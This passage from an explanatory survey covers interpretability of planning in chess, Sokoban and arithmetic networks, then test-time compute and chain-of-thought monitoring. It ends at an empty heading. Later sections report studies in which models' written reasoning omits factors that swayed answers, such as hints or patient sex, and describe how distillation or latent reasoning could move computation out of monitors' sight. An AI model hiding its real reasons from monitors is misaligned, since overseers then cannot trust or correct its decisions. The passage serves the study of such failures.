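The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening mate on the next move, and were more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead. They acknowledge that probing can show only a correlation, because a probe may be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept.

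### Teaching grandmasters from search lines

Those probes could find only concepts that someone had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's search trees to find concepts that people lacked.

Schut and colleagues assumed that the line AlphaZero prefers in a search often has more of some concept than the lines it rejects. They represented the concept as a list of weights, v, one for each activation in a layer, and required that

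v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every depth t

Here z⁺(t) stands for the network's activations at the position t moves along the preferred line, and z⁻(t) for those at the same depth along a rejected one. The product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, so it measures how strongly the concept is present. Of the lists that meet the condition, the method picks the one with the smallest total weight size, which leaves most weights at zero. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the method reverses the inequality.

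The researchers used two tests to filter the resulting concepts. For the first, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder, because activations from human games could reproduce them as well as those from AlphaZero's games could.

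Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, next studied the same puzzles with the main lines from AlphaZero's search, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
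| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The gains are less certain than they look as percentages, because each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

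The players' comments suggest that some of them learned an idea. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3, but after seeing AlphaZero's line, explained that the pawn on h6 would give White's pawns something to attack. This grandmaster found none of the four moves for that concept in the first test and two of four in the last.

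Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster tested on it found AlphaZero's move in the first test but rejected the correct move in the last, because of a reply that AlphaZero rates as misplacing the rook.

The search trace in the Nim example listed cases but not what they had in common. AlphaZero's traces helped researchers find a common feature, but only because the researchers could look for it in the network's activations. The Nim search program also has preferred and rejected moves, but it has no activations to compare. Schut and colleagues also never wrote the new concepts down as rules. They showed examples to the grandmasters, who put the ideas into words.

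### Look-ahead in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's search and asked whether its network still looks ahead. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its developers trained it on the results of searches by an earlier Leela, so it is distilled from search. Playing without search, it is rated above 2600 on Lichess.

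This network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for a future move at the square where the piece would land. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6 and Black's pawn has to take it. On the third move, counting each player's turn as a move, White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

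Researchers replaced a chess network's tenth-layer activations at the third move's destination square with those from a slightly altered position. On average, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Cutting this link, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights.

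Jenner and colleagues found good evidence of look-ahead, but search also requires comparing alternatives. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and chose positions where look-ahead was likely, and they say they can't describe the algorithm precisely.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the seventh move, the player's fourth turn. Probes could recover a little information about it. He also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is closer to search, because the network appears to compare two continuations.

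Cruz also found that the network handles different kinds of positions differently. The link that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single component of that type mattered much. Some components were more active when a line ended in checkmate, and others when it didn't.

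The network might produce all these measurements by matching a great many stored patterns rather than working anything out. One pattern could match positions with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4. Patching h4 would disrupt that pattern, and a probe could read the rook's destination from it. Cruz says he can't rule out "sophisticated pattern matching", and a collection of patterns would explain why the mechanism varies so much with the type of position.

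Two findings are harder to explain as stored patterns. Cruz found that the same components handle the third, fifth and seventh moves when a similar arrangement of squares comes up later in the line, so any patterns must be fairly general. Jenner and colleagues found components that follow the movements of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook components from passing on information from the rook's destination square, and they did the same for knights and bishops. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the components for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to calculate what the piece would do from its new square, which would be less necessary if it had stored a pattern for the whole combination.

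The network probably uses both search and heuristics. Explaining a single move may not require knowing which one produced it, since any chess player would accept "the rook will give mate on h4" as a reason, and the experiments show that the move depends on it.

### Look-ahead that the final layers override

An algorithm found in a network's weights may not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network and worked out which move it would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where stopping at some intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network played a different one.

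They repeated the look-ahead tests on these "forgotten" puzzles, with similar results. The third move's destination still mattered more than most other squares, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. So the network seems to have found the winning line by looking ahead. Even the part of the network that estimates the result rated the winning move higher in 97% of these puzzles.

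The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They used terms from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation to measure how each layer's preferred moves would affect king safety and threats. The later layers increasingly favoured safety. When they shifted the activations just before the final layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

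That result supports their explanation but doesn't quite prove it. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had got right. So besides removing an override, the shift may make the network favor bolder moves in general, which would help with most tactical puzzles.

When run on the forgotten puzzles, Leela's training search sent an average of 93.1% of its simulations to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network the right answer. The complete engine also finds the winning moves, given enough search.

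A researcher who studied only the look-ahead would predict the wrong move in all 8,648 positions. With the search switched on, the trace would show when the engine changed its move, but the reason it first chose a different move would still be in the network's last layers.

### A planning algorithm for Sokoban

The most detailed account of a network that plans comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained the network by reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Its design helps with planning because it runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over from one move to the next.

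In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes abandoned one that led nowhere. When the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving, the planned routes became more accurate.

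To change the network's plans, the researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations so that the network would represent the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random changes of the same size. In tests of the player's own route, the player went the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes.

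In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied another network of this design and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of activations matching the board, and the researchers inspected all of them by hand. In many channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later move from there in a particular direction.

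The weights that connect these channels showed how the network makes a plan:

1. It marks the squares next to the boxes and the targets as possible starts and ends of routes.
2. One group of weights extends each route by a square in the same direction, and a weaker group lets it turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend routes also spread these values back along them, which erases dead ends and lets other routes take over.
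4. If two routes need a box to leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

This is much closer to search than anything found in Leela's network, because this network generates routes, drops those that fail and keeps the one that wins. The account also led to a successful prediction. The researchers had worked out that long routes fade before they connect, so they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times stronger. A network trained only on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

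The account is incomplete because the researchers could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. Of the rest, 59 carry routes and 16 record the next action or the positions of objects. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 route channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, so the unlabelled channels are probably less important than the route channels but still have some effect.

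None of this took much computing. Jenner and colleagues ran all their chess experiments in about a day on one fast graphics processor, and Cruz needed two days on a consumer graphics card. The work mainly took expert time, which in Sokoban included looking through every channel. The design of these networks also helped a lot, because they keep separate activations for each square of the board. Without that, the researchers would not have known where to look for information about a rook's future move to h4.

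### Arithmetic from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) worked out in some detail how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =", even though language models have no board to match activations to. They used questions that the models got right, and in their main example, Llama3-8B, all the numbers were at most 1,000.

Researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. When they replaced everything else with its average activity, the remaining parts kept 96% of the full model's support for the correct answer. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

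Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers in the question falls within a certain range. No single neuron has to compute the answer, 158, because many small effects overlap there and together make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

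An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. The test was fairly lenient, because it accepted a match when a neuron's strongest responses overlapped with the pattern by more than 60%. Nearly half of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, so subtraction doesn't simply reuse the neurons for addition.

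By the usual standards of the field, this is a very good account of the weights, but it doesn't explain well why 226 − 68 is 158. People subtract column by column with a short rule, and a model that had learned this rule would be easy to explain. Llama3-8B instead learned thousands of heuristics. Each makes sense, but a list of the ones active on one question is about as helpful as the tables of replies in Nim. The list is long because of what the model learned, and no search was involved.

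The Sokoban network is also made of small rules, such as extending a route by one square. It applies the same few rules at every square and every step, so a short description covers nearly everything it does when it plans. The arithmetic neurons mostly have their own separate ranges, so a full description has to go through them one by one. Search procedures generally repeat a few operations many times, which makes their algorithms easier to understand, even inside a trained network.

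The comparison is uneven, though, because one network is small, plays a single game and has a convenient layout, while the other is a language model with eight billion parameters that learned arithmetic among many other things. A fair test would analyze two networks of similar size and ability on the same task, one that plans and one that doesn't.

### Where the goal is stored

Wentworth's proposal for aligning AI depends on finding where a search process gets its target. In the Nim search program, that place was the label on the empty table. A network that searches should have something similar, because it has to compare candidates by how good their outcomes are. Learned heuristics don't need this comparison, because each rule was useful for the goal during training and none has to represent it. A person would have to infer the goal from the rules' combined behavior, and changing the goal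 could mean changing most of the rules.

The main objection is that training may rarely produce an internal search. A network must produce each answer in a fixed number of steps, but it has a lot of room to store patterns. Comparing alternatives uses up those limited steps, while adding another heuristic only takes up storage. Training rewards correct answers and does little to keep the weights simple, so it should favour a large collection of efficient heuristics.

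Arithmetic fits this objection well, since the models learned a bag of heuristics even though a short, general method exists. The objection doesn't hold everywhere, because training by reward alone produced a planner in Sokoban. The network's repeated layers made planning easier there, although Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a more ordinary design. Leela's network is between these two cases, since its look-ahead depends on the type of position and other preferences can override it.

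Of these networks, the Sokoban planner seems the most likely to keep its goal in one place. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can identify its learned value function, the quantities it uses to judge its options. Targets produce positive values in the route channels, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network chooses the strongest route.

But those values don't record how long a route is, even though the network was trained with a small penalty for every step and tends to choose shorter routes. It usually chooses a short route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. Reading only the values would miss this preference, and removing it would require changing how routes grow.

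The experiments also did not give the planner a new goal. Bush and colleagues made the network take a longer route, but counted an attempt as a success only if the network still solved the level. Wentworth's proposal would require getting the same planner to pursue a different goal, such as pushing the boxes into corners.

Evidence from Leela's network complicates both sides of the argument. If researchers found and replaced the goal of its look-ahead, the final layers could still reject the moves that the look-ahead found, as they did in the forgotten puzzles. But heuristics can also be easier to adjust than the argument assumes. Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's preference for safety, a learned heuristic with no known location, by shifting one layer's activations in a single direction. The adjustment was imprecise, however. On the set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519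 puzzles it had missed before but no longer solved 129 others.

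## Language models that reason at length before answering

The Sokoban network stored its plans in grids of numbers, and researchers had to go through every channel to read them. A language model that reasons before it answers writes many of its intermediate steps in ordinary words. If that text is a good record of the computation, moving ability out of the weights and into longer reasoning could make a system easier to understand, contrary to the argument about lost structure.

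### Chains, votes, trees and teams

The most familiar form of test-time compute is a long chain of thought. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each from all the text before it. Developers get longer and more useful chains through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. Brown (2026), an OpenAI researcher, points out in the lecture *RL for LLMs* that accuracy and response length rose together during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model.

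Another form is to run many attempts in parallel and select among them. The simplest way to select is by majority vote. Brown cites Minerva, a Google model whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting, though voting stops helping before 100 attempts. In best-of-N, a scoring program picks the answer instead.

In explicit tree search, a separate program controls the search. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) describes several such systems. In Tree of Thoughts, the outside program has the language model propose and rate partial solutions, then selects which to extend and which to drop. Others use Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Developers can also set up a team of agents, copies of a model that work on a problem together. A single chain of reasoning has to be written in sequence, so waiting for it eventually becomes the bottleneck, while a team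 can work on several things at once.

Tree search and best-of-N are search in the strict sense, because they generate candidates, evaluate them and keep the best. A majority vote barely qualifies, because it evaluates answers by how often they occur. A team of agents is searching if its members try rival approaches, but not if they divide up a job with a known method. Whether a chain of thought is a search depends on what the model writes. A chain that works through a long division is one calculation in small steps, like the 16-stage model of rule 54, but one that tries an approach, abandons it and tries another is a search. Kang and colleagues describe chains of this second kind as search trees written out in a line.

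The search tree is hard to reconstruct from the written reasoning, however. A model may write something like "let me try a different approach" without identifying which earlier step it is returning to. Kang and colleagues trained small models on puzzles, including Sokoban with two boxes, using two versions of the same search records. In one version, every step included a label for the state it continued from. Models trained on that version solved more puzzles and needed fewer steps. Without the labels, a model that could see its whole history did not reliably beat an ordinary search program that used a language model to score one state at a time. A person would need the same labels to reconstruct the tree, so in this case making the trace more readable also improved the model's performance.

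### Performance against compute

According to Brown, OpenAI's o1 reasoned for seconds, its o3 reasoned for minutes, and its model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad reasoned for hours. By 2026, systems built around such models were running for days or weeks.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how the extra computation affects performance. On most benchmarks, they gave models far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five benchmarks below.

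| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
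| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks differed greatly between models. The small gains in software mean only that evaluators already allow large budgets there. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The models could also submit an answer, think again and submit another. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. One would expect this difference from search, because its results depend on how well it evaluates candidates. A model working on a real problem seldom has a perfectly reliable way to check its answers, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

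On cybersecurity tasks the budget makes a larger difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. In an earlier set of cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes more tokens than the one before.

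Such results look like a steady climb on a chart with a logarithmic axis for compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that brute force can produce a similar line, so the chart alone doesn't show how cleverly a model searches. The essay's guess is that o1 does better than brute force, but it finds little evidence for this in the figures OpenAI released.

Test-time compute can also replace training, as it did in Hex. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute per answer to make up for it. At that rate, increasing test-time compute tenfold has about the same effect as increasing training compute fivefold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts the equivalent training increase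 at three to ten times and adds that the gains often level off after test-time compute has grown by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand. Neither figure fits every task, and MIRI notes that larger models gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks.

### How much of the gain is longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning at a given length, and it can teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Only the second moves ability from the weights into the reasoning trace. Ord tries to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

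Ord compares a reasoning model with the model it started from. He plots the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it writes, which gives a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Then he finds the point on the line where the reasoning model writes only as much as the original did. The gap between the two models' scores at that point is the gain from better reasoning. The rest of the increase in score, up to the longest chains, is the gain from longer reasoning.

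| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest chains were about 30 times the original length. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had put the share at only about half. They measured the contribution of training by turning off the reasoning model's thinking, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the original. Ord's method corrects for this.

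The estimate relies on one early reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on an assumption about which earlier model it was developed from. A straight line also can't continue past 100%, though Ord finds that longer reasoning is still the larger part with any reasonable curve. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis on later models, because successive releases differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning.

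Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against concluding that recent AI progress has come mostly from using more compute on every answer. Models now take on bigger tasks, which require more tokens just as they require more hours from a person. Redwood would count as inference scaling only a rise in cost relative to a person's cost for the same task. The essay illustrates this with invented data, but AISI later found a similar pattern in real runs. The number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, even when AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task.

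The objection does not undermine Ord's three figures, because each compares scores on a fixed set of questions. But Redwood's point means that a trace of ten million tokens does not necessarily record a search through ten million tokens' worth of alternatives. Much of the trace may be work that any method would have to do, such as writing the program the user asked for.

### A smaller model that thinks for longer

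*Monitoring monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether this shift makes models harder to understand. It measures how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the kinds of property a monitor may have to predict: what influenced an answer, which steps the model took (whether it used a certain theorem, for example), or whether the output has some feature such as cheating on a programming task.

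Influence is the hardest to score, because nobody can see directly why a model gave one particular answer. The method compares many answers with and without the suspected influence. Suppose a model chooses option C 50% of the time when the question includes a hint towards C, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. At least 30 of every 50 hinted answers, or 60%, must then be due to the hint:

minimum share due to the hint = (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.60

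If the chains acknowledge the hint's influence in only 45% of those answers, the score for this part is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The full measure also accounts for false alarms, since a monitor could otherwise get a perfect score by reporting an influence every time.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. They also compared a larger model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned long enough to match its ability. The smaller model was easier to monitor, though it needed more computation overall.

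This comparison comes close to testing the argument about search, because it holds ability roughly constant while moving some of it from the weights into computation at the time of use. The result goes against the argument's conclusion, at least if the goal is monitorability. However, the argument was about the reasons for decisions, and monitoring requires much less than knowing those reasons. A monitor can correctly report that a hint affected an answer without being able to predict how the model would have answered a slightly different question. The longer chains may also have contained more calculation rather than more search.

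### Training models to write less

If chains of thought were easier to monitor because they were long, shortening them should make them harder to monitor. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of four to eight billion parameters to reason in fewer tokens. One method cut off any answer that exceeded a fixed length, another gave the model a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

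They tested whether a monitor could tell when a user's views had swayed the model's advice, or a misleading remark its answer to a medical question. Monitorability mostly survived when chains of thought were shortened, which makes sense because a model can admit in a single sentence that a user's suggestion mattered. Monitorability fell only when chains became far shorter, and the size of the fall depended on how much they had shrunk from the model's original length rather than on their remaining length.

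The experiment makes length alone an unlikely explanation for the OpenAI result. It does not replicate OpenAI's experiment, however, because it used small models and changed them by further training.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, meaning how well the chain reflects what actually determines the model's answers. They showed a second model one question with the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. It made the prediction once without the chain of thought and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the chain provides:

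(accuracy with the chain − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, a rise from 60% to 75% is 15 of a possible 40 points, or 37.5%. Before the extra training, the three models scored between 29.8% and 38.4%, so their chains produced only about a third of the gain that a perfect explanation would have.

Shorter reasoning lowered the faithfulness score in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the models became less consistent. One model had originally followed a clear rule, predicting diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients in the next lower glucose range, while its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor. In another case, cutting the length of the reasoning by 65% raised the score slightly. Changes in faithfulness were much more closely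 related to changes in consistency than to changes in length.

The most troubling result is that reading the original models' chains, before any shortening, made predictions 2 to 3 points less accurate than having no chain when the second question differed in a way that changed the model's answer. Those are the cases where someone would most want a reason, because they show why the model gave one answer and not another. An ideal predictor, given the model's most common answer to every question, would have gained 6 to 10 points on them.

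### Answers that depend on the written steps

A chain of thought could be a rationalization that the model writes after its answer is effectively settled. Xin (2026) tested for this in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* with a task in which every correct step is known. The model has to track four lettered objects in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue.

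In one family, the smallest models, with 0.6 billion parameters, carried the error through to the final answer 16–18% of the time, while those with 14 billion did so 97–100% of the time. Small models often failed to follow the error because they couldn't keep track of the boxes, but the trend held when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to that point. No model went back to the true arrangement in more than 6% of cases. When the models had to answer without writing steps, the capable ones did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

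On this task the text is the model's working memory, so reading it reveals the computation. A single pass through a network produces no comparable record, and Jenner, Cruz and others needed probes and patching to recover even a few future chess moves from one. Xin's task is unusually favourable, though, because each written line contains everything the model needs to produce the next. Earlier research by Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought on many ordinary tasks, probably because they could often answer without them.

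Even when an answer depends on the chain, the chain can also omit something important. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues showed that, when a hint changed a reasoning model's answer, the model mentioned the hint less than half the time. The usual defence is that multiple-choice questions with hints are too easy to be a fair test, because the model can take the hint without reasoning and so doesn't need the chain.

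Bürger and colleagues ruled out that defence by looking only at answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without a chain. In one task, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions based on a patient's record. The patient's sex affected at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" affected at least 24%. The chains almost never included either as a factor.

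Bürger and colleagues then tested when the patient's sex influenced the answer. They took a chain written without the patient's sex, added it at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis, and had the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect (14% for the thyroxine field). Most of the influence must therefore work through the chain, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps that are about something else. They do not know the mechanism, and they tested models of at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks. They expect a property to become visible if the model needs many consecutive steps devoted to it.

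If that is right, a chain of thought shows some kinds of computation much better than others. The model has to use the text to work out a plan that is too long to compute internally, so a reader may be able to find the plan there. A quick judgement that makes one diagnosis seem more likely comes from the weights and may not appear in the text. Similarly, Leela's search statistics on Plaskett's Puzzle could not show why the network gave the winning check a low rating.

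A well-written chain of thought can still omit a factor that influenced the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains for legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the chain includes everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on both. But a chain that argues for a diagnosis entirely from laboratory values could have full coverage even if the patient's sex had been the deciding factor.

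### Finding the step that mattered

Even when a model uses every step it writes, a reader may not be able to tell which steps decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026) measured each step's effect by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its own chain of reasoning and recording how often it reached the same final answer. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points.

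The paper's opening example is a geometry problem. At one point the model writes that it may have set up the problem incorrectly, and the probability of its eventual answer does not change. About 85 steps later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look almost interchangeable, but the second leads the model to a wrong sign and raises the probability of its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

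In a small model with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of reasoning steps were consequential, and the share was lower with thinking on. Language models that read the reasoning chain were bad at identifying those steps. The best untrained model scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% of it on chains that ended in a right one.

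The other 98% of steps may still have been necessary, because the measure captures only how much a step changes the forecast. A step that the model was certain to take scores zero even if it was necessary. Every step of the Nim search program would score zero, because restarting it from any point always gives the same move. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The same caution applies to their finding that the share of responses already likely to succeed at the first step rose from 24% to 61% when thinking mode was switched on. They interpret this as the model having effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But the forecast at the first step depends on the rest of the reasoning taking place. A model with a reliable method of finding the answer would get the same forecast even if it did not yet know the answer.

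The experiment shows that the wording of a step is a poor guide to its effect. A person explaining a chess combination can usually name the move that made it work. Finding the equivalent step in a chain of thought took thousands of reruns, which located the step in the text but did not explain why it mattered.

### More text than anyone can read

The chains in all these studies were short enough for a patient person to read. Du and colleagues report that even a small thinking model writes hundreds of steps on a mathematics problem, sometimes more than a thousand. Agents on long tasks produce far more. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

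A person reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute gets through roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, since three words take up about four tokens. Reading one million tokens would take 50 hours, to check work that a skilled person could have done in about one hour. The 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for a single cyber task would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time reading. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens, which would take about 25 working years to read.

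These figures overstate the amount of new text, because token budgets of this kind usually count the model's input as well as its output, and an agent processes the same input many times. Even if only a hundredth of the billion-token run were new text, a person would need 500 hours to read it.

The models cannot keep all of such a record in their context either. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the system replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The full log would therefore include text that the model no longer had when it made its later choices. The summaries are much shorter and might be a better guide to those choices, but researchers would first have to test whether they include the information that mattered.

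In practice, another model has to read large traces and act as the monitor. Monitorability is a suitable measure here because it tests whether the monitor answers a particular question correctly, though it doesn't test whether anyone understands the run. A person who receives the monitor's answer has a summary of a trace they haven't read, produced by a network whose weights they can't explain.

Developers also cannot find out in advance what a long run will contain. Brown, speaking about safety tests, imagines models that operate for months, and says that the only way to be sure how one will behave after a month is to run it for a month. This is a practical version of Park's argument from irreducibility. Both arguments leave room for coarse predictions, and AISI is trying to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs.

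### Smaller networks, denser weights

Longer reasoning might also affect how easy the weights are to interpret. Ryan Kidd considered this in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025). If a model can make up for a smaller network by reasoning longer, researchers will have fewer neurons to label. But a small model with the same ability might need to represent about as many features as a large one, so each neuron would take part in more of them. Kidd thought this denser packing could be a worse obstacle than size, and left open whether interpretability would get easier or harder.

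None of the measurements in the studies above settles the question. Researchers would need to compare how much they can explain of two equally capable models, a small one that reasons at length and a large one that answers quickly. Guan and colleagues made that comparison for the models' chains of thought but not for their weights.

Kidd was more hopeful about the written reasoning, arguing that people can supervise a model better if more of its thinking takes place in readable language, provided developers don't move to reasoning that bypasses language. Kidd also expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to reward good steps as well as good results, but withdrew that expectation in a note later added to the post, and now regards more such training as bad for safety. Rewarding the final answer does not specifically train a model to keep its steps informative.

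In a reply to the post, the writer Gwern Branwen doubted that the reasoning would stay in the trace. Whenever a model solves a problem by long reasoning, developers can delete the dead ends and train the next model on what remains, so that it reaches the solution directly. Branwen compared this to the way AlphaZero distills its own searches. Ord discusses the same possibility in a report on governance, and mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

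This would hide much of what longer reasoning had made visible to people trying to interpret the model. The developer has the full record of how the first model found its answer, including the approaches that failed. The successor gives a similar answer after a few lines of text, and whatever it learned from those failures is in its weights.

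## Reasoning that does not pass through readable text

Distillation can move only a limited amount of reasoning out of the text, because a standard language model can do only a fixed number of dependent steps before it writes its next token. Any longer calculation has to pass through the text it writes. Some newer designs remove this limit by carrying unreadable numbers from one round of computation to the next. A model with such a design could do a calculation as long as any in a chain of thought without writing any of it down.

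### The longest unreadable path

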